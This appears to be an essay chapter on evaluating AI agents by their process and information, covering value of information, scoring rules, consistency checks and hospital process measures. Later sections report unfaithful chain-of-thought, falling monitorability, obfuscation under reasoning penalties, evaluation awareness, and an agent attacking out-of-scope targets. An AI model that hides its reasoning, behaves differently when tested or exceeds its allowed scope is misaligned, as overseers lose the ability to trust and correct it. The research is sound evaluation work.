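Some of the deviations that AgentPex flags are trivial. In one run, the agent correctly canceled two conflicting reservations for a customer and said that the itinerary now made more sense. AgentPex counted the remark as a forbidden subjective comment. In 11 cases, Claude did simple arithmetic, such as $248 + $259 = $507, without using the required calculator. This can save time when the sum is right but can also introduce an error that nobody notices, so Sharma and colleagues ask whether it is a "feature or bug". They also found that AgentPex can count one mistake several times. For example, an invented value in a tool call may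 violate the rules for that tool, depart from the predicted plan and lead to the wrong final state.

Outcome checks can be just as rigid. Cao and colleagues describe a customer with a family emergency who wanted to cancel a ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, change it or add insurance. It then offered to book her a new flight for $186, and she accepted. The simulation ended before GPT-5 could make the booking, so the database stayed unchanged and the run passed. The policy allowed the booking, but making it would have failed the run, because the task's designers had assumed that an unchanged database was the only acceptable result.

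The best response to this problem is to check constraints instead of an exact path. A constraint rules out certain actions, or certain orders of actions, and leaves the rest to the agent. AgentPex already extracts some such rules. One type requires one action before another, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an account. Another lists two tool calls that must not follow each other and gives the reason.

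For the migration agents, an exact procedure would require the restore test before every migration. A constraint would require only that, before changing the live database, the agent has good evidence that a complete copy exists somewhere else. An agent can meet the constraint by running the restore test, but it might also do so by making a verified copy, migrating the copy and leaving the original untouched. The careless agent still fails because it has never tested its backup.

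Writing a good constraint means working out what a rule is for. If the calculator rule exists to prevent wrong totals, a reviewer can check that every total the agent gives a customer is correct, however the agent calculated it. If the company needs a record of every calculation for its auditors, using the calculator is part of the requirement, and mental arithmetic is a violation. Instructions to agents often don't make a rule's purpose clear. Sharma and colleagues suggest separating mandatory rules from advice, and reporting violations by severity so that developers don't miss a skipped identity check among hundreds of remarks about style.

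A program can check some constraints from the transcript, such as whether the identity check came before the account change or whether a tool call had the right format. Deciding whether the agent had good enough evidence that the backup was complete requires judgment. Sharma and colleagues recommend sending these two kinds of check to different graders, which would limit model judges to questions that a program can't answer.

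Constraints also have to be specific enough for reviewers to apply consistently. Gritta and colleagues want checklist questions to be factual and precise but still allow different routes to the answer, which they call "a tricky balancing act". They also recommend reviewing the questions regularly, because a step that was necessary with one tool may be pointless with its replacement. Even then, a list of constraints covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. A rule against deleting a storage volume without checking what uses it would have caught the mistake at PocketOS, but a company that had never considered that danger might not have had one.

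## Judging what the agent knew, believed and should have found out

A reviewer can fault the deletion at PocketOS even if nobody had written a rule against it, because the agent didn't know whether the live system used the volume and could have checked before deleting it. In an information review, reviewers judge decisions by what the agent knew and what it could have found out.

Baron and Hershey distinguish between actor information, which only the decision maker has, judge information, which only the reviewer has, and joint information, which both have. The reviewer should judge the agent's choice on actor and joint information, which together make up everything the agent had when choosing, and set judge information aside. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest analyzing decisions that turn out badly again from the decision maker's point of view at the time. Judge information can include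 more than the result. For instance, a reviewer may have heard from another team that the backup software skips very large files. If the agent couldn't have learned this, the reviewer shouldn't hold it against the agent.

### Reconstructing what the agent had

For an AI agent, a reviewer can do most of this from the transcript:

1. Find the step at which the agent committed itself, and hide everything after it.
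2. List what was in view, meaning the instructions, messages, files and tool results that the model had as input at that step.
3. List what was one query away, such as a file it could have opened, a record it could have looked up or a person it could have asked, and what each query would have cost.
4. Judge the choice on what was in view, then decide whether the agent should have looked anything up before acting.
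5. Write down the verdict, and only then read how the run ended.

In long runs, it can be hard to tell what the agent could see at a given step, because the scaffold may shorten or remove older text to stay within the model's input limit. Six hours into a run, a warning from the first hour may still be in the transcript but no longer in the model's input. The reviewer therefore needs a record of the exact input at each step.

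Reviewers see the result last so that outcome bias and hindsight bias don't distort the lists or the verdict. If they receive only decisions from failed runs, they can guess the result anyway, so a company should include decisions from runs that ended well.

*EgoUseBench* (2026) includes such a review of agents that use websites while receiving images from a first-person point of view. When requests were ambiguous, the agents reached the correct final state in 78 of 112 runs, and an outcome review would give all 78 full marks. The researchers read each of these 78 runs up to the step at which the agent selected the item it kept, to judge whether it could have known which item the user meant. In 69 of the 78, at least two items still fitted the request. The agent had received a clarifying answer in only three. However, the agents succeeded more often than blind guessing between two items would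 allow, so they may have been following weak cues.

A list of the information available to a model doesn't show how the model interpreted it, but the model's written reasoning sometimes does. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received a meaningless placeholder instead of a task and could either act or ask for information. In some responses, the models acknowledged that the task was missing but acted anyway.

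Courts use similar standards. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances, which can include finding out about a danger. Under the business judgment rule in American corporate law, courts generally don't second-guess directors who acted in good faith, without a conflict of interest and on adequate information, even if the company lost money. Directors who didn't inform themselves lose this protection. In 1985, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against Trans Union's directors, even though they had approved a sale at well above the market price, because they had decided after a two-hour meeting with little information about the company's value. Unlike a negligence claim, which normally requires actual harm, an information review can also cover careless decisions that ended well.

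### The value of looking

Reviewers have to judge an agent's choice not to check something as a separate decision. If they considered only what the agent knew, it could avoid blame by not checking. The careless migration agent, for example, has never seen a sign of an incomplete backup because it never tests its backups.

The *value of information*, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966, is how much better the expected result becomes if the agent learns a fact before choosing:

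VOI = Σ P(x | I) × max EU(a | I, x) − max EU(a | I)

*x* is a possible answer, *I* is the information the agent already has, and each maximum is over the available actions *a*. The first term averages the expected utility of the best action after each possible answer, and the last is the expected utility of the best action without an answer. Looking is worthwhile if the difference is greater than the utility lost by looking.

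The formula uses only information that was available beforehand, so a reviewer can apply it without knowing what the agent would have found. Baron and Hershey note that the argument for gathering more information is equally valid whether the decision ends well or badly, although people may be more likely to notice the argument after a bad result.

In the migration example, 1 in 20 of the careless agent's backups is incomplete and 1 in 100 of its migrations fails partway. Suppose losing the records costs $100,000. Without a restore test, the expected loss per migration is 1/20 × 1/100 × $100,000 = $50. Suppose the test costs $15 and reveals nine in ten incomplete backups, and the agent then makes a new backup at negligible cost. The test reduces the expected loss by $45, to $5, so skipping it to save $15 is a bad decision even if the migration goes perfectly.

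If a loss costs only $10,000, the test reduces the expected loss from $5 to $0.50, so it is worth $4.50. Skipping it is then the right decision, even in the rare migration that loses records. The two choices break even when a loss costs about $33,300. The agent therefore needs at least a rough idea of what the records are worth, and it may have to ask if its instructions don't include one.

Information has no value if no possible answer would change the choice. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a physician orders a test so inaccurate that an antibiotic is the best treatment whatever the result. Subjects still gave the decision to order it average ratings between 1.15 and 1.40, on the scale where 1 means correct and -1 means incorrect, but the opposite choice would also have been reasonable in both cases. Reviewers of agents may also give credit for checks that couldn't have changed the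 agent's decision.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes this problem for agents that rely on facts stored earlier, such as a customer's address. Suppose a stored address has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a check gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, and declining to act costs $10. If the check confirms the address, the chance that it is wrong falls to 1.2 percent, and if not, it rises to 50 percent. The value of the check depends on the cost of using a wrong address:

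| Cost of using a wrong address | Best choice | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Below $20 | Use the address, even after a failed check | $0 |
| $100 | Use the address only if the check confirms it | $7.20 |
| Above $820 | Decline, even after a successful check | $0 |

At very high stakes, the agent needs a more reliable check before it can act at all.

### Whether agents ask and check when they should

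To test whether agents ask useful questions, an evaluator has to know how valuable each missing fact is. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling and routing, for which a program can calculate that value. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, while a simulated operator has information about what has changed that day. In one task, the records list 11:40 as the deadline for a vehicle's return, but that day's deadline is 10:00.

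For each missing fact, the program calculates how badly an agent that doesn't know it could do with the safest available plan:

Δ = min max {loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true}

The minimum is over all plans. A plan has a loss of 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if it is impossible to carry out. If the same plan is best whatever the answer, Δ is 0 and the agent gains nothing by asking. Many of the useful facts have a "twin", a similar fact that concerns another object and has a Δ of 0. In the routing task, the twin is that a second vehicle must be back by 10:40.

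Three of the four models asked questions regularly. Before submitting a plan, they learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered, but also 32 to 41 percent of the twins. On the main group of large tasks, they showed no clear preference for useful facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task in that group but learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss of first plan | Loss of first plan if given all facts | Loss of final plan |
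|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The models could revise a plan twice if the operator rejected it. An evaluator who saw only the final plans would rate the first three models about equally, although GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans were clearly better.

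The choice of operator also matters. In 79 sessions, human operators replying to a wrong plan left out the fact that would correct it 43 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary simulated operator. Tang and colleagues therefore adjusted their simulated operator to behave more like the human ones.

The results may exaggerate how badly the models ask questions. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so an agent can't learn anything by asking whether something has changed today, which a sensible planner would ask first. Unlike the value of information, Δ also ignores how likely each fact is, so a question about a very unlikely road closure can count as much as one about a likely delay.

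*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, also found that agents missed necessary questions and asked unnecessary ones. The best agent obtained only 44.3 percent of the details available only from the user, and between 60 and 77 percent of the agents' questions were necessary. A benchmark that counts only missed questions would favor an agent that asks about everything. HiL-Bench penalizes both errors, according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026).

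Agents can do better by estimating the value of a question before asking it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on household planning. The method satisfied users' preferences 13 to 15 percent better than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake, the method sometimes favored acting without asking. A reviewer should likewise not fault an agent for failing to ask about a choice that is easy to undo.

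In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a similar calculation for tasks including flight booking and medical diagnosis. It matched or beat the best rules they had tuned by hand for each task.

Agents can also check too much. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave agents data files in unknown formats. An agent could test parts of the format before running its code, or run the code and see whether it worked. Each test and each run reduced the reward, by amounts that varied between tasks. An agent using the small model Qwen3-8B always tested first, regardless of these amounts, and so did a version trained with reinforcement learning.

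In a simpler game, one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can choose a box or check one first, but each check multiplies the prize by a factor γ, such as 0.8. The best policy is to choose a box once its probability of holding the prize exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box. Qwen3-8B followed this policy in 23 percent of games, and in 94 percent when it was told each box's probability. The 23 percent is a poor measure of decision quality, because the best policy depends on probabilities that the model didn't have. The 94 percent shows that even a small model can judge well whether a check is worth shrinking the prize if it has the right probabilities.

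A model's estimates of what it knows may be far off. When Ding and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B how confident it was that it could answer factual questions without searching, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. A statistical correction reduced the gap to about 3 points. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (2026), which tested agents that pay for each passage they retrieve, also identifies knowing when they have enough evidence as a central difficulty.

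### Beliefs whose answers arrive

Reviewers have to assess an agent's beliefs as well as its choices, because deciding not to check can be reasonable given a mistaken belief. For example, an agent in a security exercise may attack a real computer without checking because it believes the computer is part of the simulation.

An evaluator can ask the agent for a probability before it acts, then score the answer once the truth is known. The *Brier score* is the squared error

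(p − o)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that an agent gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. If it believes the probability is *q*, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q.

Some natural scoring rules reward an agent for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose an agent believes that an event has a 70 percent chance and the evaluator uses the plain error, |p − o|, where p is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting 70 percent gives an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 100 percent gives 0.30. With the Brier score, which squares the error, the honest report has the lower expected score, 0.21 compared with 0.30.

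Luck still affects each score, so an evaluator needs many forecasts, and even a large number may not be enough when the outcome is rare. If 1 in 2,000 migrations loses records, an agent that always puts the risk at zero has an expected Brier score only 0.00000025 worse than one that reports the correct risk. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome. Under this rule, an agent that put the risk at zero receives an infinite penalty, but only once a loss has occurred and the evaluator knows about it.

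It is more practical to ask the agent about a common fact that the rare outcome depends on. The company could ask how likely each backup is to be complete, then test the backups itself. If 1 in 20 is incomplete, testing 60 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one incomplete backup, which would show that an agent that always claimed to be certain its backups were complete was wrong.

### Beliefs whose answers don't arrive

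An evaluator can also find mistakes without knowing the correct answers, by checking whether an agent's answers are consistent with each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 related questions about future events. The table shows how often the models' answers strongly violated a consistency rule, meaning by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

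| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals never fall over time, and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Random variation between answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations of the rewording rule.

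The method also works for decisions whose results nobody can observe. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether 1,560 defendants should get bail, then changed the defendants' criminal records and had it decide again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but would have granted it if the defendant's record had been worse. An evaluator can tell that something is wrong with these decisions without knowing what the defendants would have done if released.

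In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure an inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it without risk. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance and its opposite 50 percent. If it treated these as fair prices, it would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and $0.50 for one worth $1 if it doesn't. It would pay $1.10 in total for two tickets that together always return $1.

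In Paleka and colleagues' measure, prices move as the trader trades, which makes the profit smaller. A trader who moves a price from *p₀* to *p* earns log(p/p₀) if that event happens and log[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)] if it doesn't. In the example, the best strategy is to move the event's price from 0.60 to about 0.55 and its opposite's from 0.50 to about 0.45. The trader then earns the same profit whatever happens:

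−2 log[√(0.6 × 0.5) + √(0.4 × 0.5)] ≈ 0.01

Paleka and colleagues count anything at or above this level as a failed check. The measure is stricter near 0 and 100 percent, where small differences in probability matter more. If an agent gives an event 1 percent and its opposite 89 percent, the total is also off from 100 percent by 10 points, but the profit is about 0.057.

They also tested whether more consistent forecasters were more accurate, using questions from prediction markets and questions written from news articles. The table gives the correlation between this measure of inconsistency and the Brier score, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

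| Check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100 percent | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Part of the correlation comes from general ability, because better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, only slightly lower than those of the combined checks. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency had higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. The study covered a limited range of models, all from 2024 or earlier.

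When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of inconsistency, the forecasts did better on the check for that inconsistency, but they didn't reliably do better on other consistency checks or become more accurate. A developer who trained an agent to pass consistency checks could therefore make the checks less informative about the agent's accuracy.

The conditional check lets the company find errors in the migration agent's estimates before any records are lost. Suppose the agent says that 1 in 100 migrations fails partway, that 1 in 20 of those has an incomplete backup, and that 1 in a million migrations loses records. The first two figures imply a loss rate of 1 in 2,000, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

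*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, is another way to evaluate reports without knowing the truth. It scores each reviewer by how well their report predicts another reviewer's. Suppose that when one reviewer notices a fault in a run, the other reports a fault 60 percent of the time, and when the first notices none, the other reports one 10 percent of the time. The evaluator then treats a report of a fault as a 60 percent forecast that the other reviewer will report one, and a report of no fault as a 10 percent forecast. These forecasts are graded with the Brier score, where lower is better. If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer who noticed a fault expects a score of 0.24 for reporting it and 0.49 for hiding it. But if both always report no fault, each scores 0.01, which is better than either could expect from honesty. Two model judges that miss the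 same faults could also get this score without colluding.

### Whether choices fit beliefs

An agent's choices can also be inconsistent with each other. Helzner's method tests whether they respond to probabilities and stakes as expected utility theory requires, without using outcomes or an answer key. It assumes that an agent chooses option *r* with probability

exp(α × ηᵣ) / Σ exp(α × ηⱼ)

where ηᵣ is the option's expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum covers all the options. The parameter α measures how strongly the agent's choices depend on expected utility. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always picks the best option.

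Helzner (2026), in *From Decision Quality to SEU Sensitivity*, gives an example with options worth 0.80, 0.78 and 0.20. For an agent with sensitivity α = 5, the formula gives probabilities of 51, 46 and 3 percent of choosing each option. With α = 100, they are 88, 12 and practically 0 percent. Both agents sometimes choose the second-best option, which is worth only 0.02 less than the best, but the more sensitive agent almost never chooses the worst. A score that counted only how often an agent chose the best option would treat choosing the second-best and choosing the worst as equal mistakes.

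Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose between insurance claims and between gambles. Each made about 300 choices at each of five settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. Temperature had a detectable effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. In the insurance task, GPT-4o's choices became less sensitive to expected utility as temperature rose. Claude's showed no clear trend, but the method could have detected only a change large enough to roughly halve α.

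Helzner uses α to compare conditions within a study, not to rate how rational a model is in general. The method must estimate the agent's beliefs and preferences from its choices, but the data only weakly constrain them. A single value of α can also hide important failures. In *AI Decision Evaluation* (2026), Helzner describes a system that handles ordinary claims well but gives too little weight to unlikely, very expensive ones.

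### Coherent but wrong

The main objection to coherence tests is that an agent can be coherent and still be wrong. Suppose the careless migration agent is certain that every backup is complete, and so puts the chance of a loss at zero. These beliefs are consistent with each other and with its choice to skip testing the backups, because a test has no value to an agent that is already certain of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the requirement that attitudes cohere as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside whether the beliefs are reasonable in the situation.

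Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster could pass several of their coherence checks by answering 50 percent to every question. They expect that a forecaster would find it difficult to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. But a consistent picture could still be false, so these checks are better at finding errors than at ruling them out.

A reviewer therefore also has to ask what the evidence supported. Nothing in the careless agent's transcript justifies certainty, since the agent has never tested a backup. The reviewer should calculate the value of the restore test using the probability that was reasonable given the agent's information, even if the agent believed something else. If the agent could have consulted company records showing that 1 in 20 backups is incomplete, the reviewer could use that rate.

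Without such records, reviewers may disagree about what estimate was reasonable, but they may not need an exact figure. If a loss costs $100,000, the $15 restore test is worth running whenever more than 1 in 60 backups is incomplete. A reviewer who estimates that 1 in 10 backups is incomplete and one who estimates 1 in 40 would both conclude that the agent should have run the test.

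## How reviews of process and information go wrong

A reviewer who requires the restore test assumes that the test reveals incomplete backups and that incomplete backups lead to losses. If either assumption is false, the reviewer favors a slower agent that is no safer. Even a sound requirement helps only if the transcript shows what the agent did and why, and if the agent works the same way when nobody is evaluating it.

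### Good procedures without better results

Medical researchers have compared approved procedures with results for decades, and the two often don't match. In *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates*, Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford (2007) collected 36 studies that measured both the quality of hospitals' care and their death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Better care went with lower mortality in 26 of the studies' 51 comparisons and with higher mortality in 9, and the other 16 showed no correlation. In one study, the hospitals with lower mortality prescribed aspirin more often but clot-dissolving drugs less often, although trials had shown that both save lives.

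Ngantcha, Le-Pogam and colleagues (2017), in *Hospital quality measures*, compared five process indicators in French hospitals with deaths within 30, 60 and 90 days of admission. The indicators came from audits of 60 to 80 randomly chosen patient records per hospital.

| What the indicator measures | Association with mortality |
|---|---|
| Staff recorded the patient's weight within two days | Lower at 30, 60 and 90 days |
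| Anesthetic records are complete | Lower at 30 days only |
| Heart attack patients left with prescriptions for four recommended drugs | None |
| The records of new cancer patients mention a meeting of specialists | None |
| Medical records are complete | None |

The result for the heart drugs is not very informative, because the confidence interval runs from a 17 percent reduction in 30-day mortality to an 18-fold increase. By the study's estimate, a hospital that recorded every patient's weight promptly would have about half the 60-day mortality of one that recorded none. Weighing helps staff notice malnutrition, but it is unlikely to halve deaths by itself. Hospitals that weigh patients promptly probably do many other things well, so prompt weighing may be more a sign of good care than a cause of survival.

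Defenders of process measures can reply that mortality is also a poor measure of care. Pitches and colleagues point out that death rates also depend on chance, on patient differences that the adjustment misses, and on unmeasured aspects of care, such as nurses' vigilance. They cite a simulation by Hofer in which a tenth of hospitals gave poor care. A quarter of the deaths in those hospitals were preventable, compared with 5 percent elsewhere. Still, only 35 percent of the poor hospitals could be identified by their high mortality, and about half of the hospitals identified this way gave acceptable care.

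A procedure that works very well can therefore have only a weak correlation with losses. Suppose a company has many versions of its migration agent. Half always run the restore test and have the careful agent's loss rate, while the rest never run it and have the careless agent's. After 500 migrations by each version, whether a version runs the test explains only about 8 percent of the variation in losses between versions, even if the company notices every loss. If the company discovers 30 percent of losses, it explains less than 3 percent.

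However, someone could use the same reply to defend a useless procedure, so at some point somebody has to compare the process with results. This is hardest when outcomes are delayed, rare or hidden, which are the same conditions that make process review attractive. Comparing the two migration agents by their losses takes about 21,000 migrations each if the company detects every loss, and about 71,000 each if it detects only 30 percent of them.

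The company can get evidence sooner by testing each causal link separately. It can remove records from copies of some backups and count how often the restore test detects the gap. It can also restore a database from an incomplete backup on a spare machine and confirm that records go missing. These experiments would validate the restore test against the danger the company had in mind, but they wouldn't reveal losses from other causes.

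### Reasoning that leaves out the real reason

Ngantcha and colleagues note that their indicators depend on what staff wrote down, which may differ from the care patients received. For agents, this problem mainly affects the model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*. The scaffold records each tool call as it happens, but the model writes the reasoning itself and may leave out what led to its choice.

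Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may choose an answer before writing a plausible justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, but write words that don't describe that computation. Or the words may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. No single test detects all three.

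Researchers usually test for invented justifications by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues ran such tests in their 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and found that a model's reasoning could omit a hint that had changed its answer.

In those tests the hint was part of the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared hints in both places. The researchers asked 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included signs of the user's own views. These signs appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, and either as a plain summary or as raw material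 such as emails. Among the answers that matched the user's views, the researchers counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models stated this less often when the views came from a tool than when they came from a message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the views.

The share of all answers with an unstated influence is

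f × (1 − v)

where *f* is the share of answers that follow the user's views and *v* is the share of those answers whose reasoning says so. In the study, *f* was between 43 and 58 percent across the four conditions. If *f* is 50 percent and *v* is 40 percent, then 30 percent of all answers match the user's views without any record of a decision to match them. Some of these may be coincidences, since each question had only two predefined sides, so the formula can overstate how much the reasoning conceals. For every model, the share of answers with an unstated influence was higher when the views came from a tool than when they came in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that gap by at most 7 percentage points.

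Even faithful reasoning is of little use to a reviewer who can't judge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had three model judges vote on whether other models' analyses of computer code were correct, partially correct or incorrect. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. They labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, often choosing "partially correct" instead. For one of the three models under review, their labels were right 42 percent of the time, less than the 53 percent they would have achieved by calling every analysis correct. Two human reviewers agreed moderately well on the same material, so it was possible to judge it with some consistency. When the researchers required quoted evidence from the code, the judges made the opposite mistake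 and accepted almost nothing.

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect a given behavior from the information it has, and it has recently declined. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning remained legible and informative.

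In the main tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. When the monitor was given only the reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer, but in a few tests Astra's reasoning still presented an answer that the experimenters had influenced as if Astra had reached it independently.

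Astra can also control how it writes its reasoning. When users asked it to reason in a particular style, such as lowercase letters only, it complied 60.9 percent of the time for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. A model with this ability could make its reasoning less informative, but the test doesn't show that Astra does so unasked. OpenAI says its findings on monitor evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text.

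Reviewers can avoid some mistakes by relying more on a model's actions. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that saw the model's actions did much better than monitors that read only its reasoning, and a sensitive monitor that saw everything missed almost nothing. But actions can't always replace reasoning. If a model does badly at safety research, its actions may not show whether it tried and failed or deliberately held back.

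In an information review, the reviewer can often judge a decision without knowing the agent's real reason for it. The careless migration agent, for example, made a bad decision when it skipped an easy restore test, whatever its reason.

### Rewarding the step that reviewers look for

A process measure can become less useful once developers use it to train or select agents. Suppose a model judge checks each transcript for a restore test, and training rewards the agent when the judge finds one. Training then favors the easiest behavior that the judge accepts, which may be a proper test or a quick restore that the agent never compares with the original. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. An agent can improve a surrogate without improving the outcome for the same reason.

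Bayes' rule shows how much information disappears. Suppose that, before any reward, a restore test appears in 95 percent of careful agents' transcripts and 5 percent of careless agents' transcripts. Finding one then has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favor of a careful agent. After training, the shares are 99 and 80 percent, and most of the careless agents' tests are perfunctory. The ratio has fallen to about 1.2, although compliance has risen. (These figures are invented.)

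Rewarding a step does the most damage when the step is only a sign of good work. If a health service paid hospitals to record patients' weight, more hospitals would record it, but they wouldn't necessarily adopt the other good practices that probably used to accompany it. This is a practical concern in France, where process indicators are now part of a program that includes public reporting and pay-for-performance. Rewarding a step works better when the step itself prevents harm. For example, a properly run restore test reveals an incomplete backup even if the agent runs it only for the reward.

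Penalizing bad reasoning creates a similar problem. Davies and Bearman cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) for the conclusion that such penalties push models to hide bad intentions rather than change their behavior. A developer who penalizes the reasoning a monitor flags could therefore get cleaner transcripts without reducing misconduct.

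Leaving an agent's reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant part of Astra's training graded its reasoning directly, yet Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. The cause is still unknown, but the increase coincided with a growing ability to complete tasks without written reasoning.

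Outcomes can become targets too. Pitches and colleagues mention a writer's sardonic suggestion that hospitals might calculate their adjusted mortality in several ways and publish the most favorable figure. The danger of gaming is therefore a reason to design process measures carefully rather than go back to outcomes alone. The company could reward the agent for finding gaps in deliberately incomplete backups, which is harder to fake than the appearance of a test. It could also keep some checks out of training and use them only for evaluation, though even those would gradually lose value if the company released whichever version scored best on them.

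### Agents that recognize a test

A process review of test runs assumes that the agent would work the same way in ordinary use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, makes this assumption doubtful.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave transcripts from 413 tests and 333 real uses to 12 models and asked which came from tests. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and among each company's closed models, the newest did best. The study doesn't cover the latest models. It measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or acts differently as a result.

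OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' use of earlier models and had GPT-6 Astra produce the next turn with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed unprompted awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of these runs, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In red-team tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41.1 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that, because of these rates and its limited testing time, the low rate of misbehavior it found was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

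How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models hardly ever mentioned it, though its researchers think it likely that models sometimes know they are being tested without writing it down.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often models acted covertly, and one by Knecht and colleagues in which such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57 percent on tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test,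 so stated recognition can't explain the improvement, although recognition that the models left unstated still might.

An agent that recognizes a test can also behave worse than it would in use, because it may believe its actions have no real consequences. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions.

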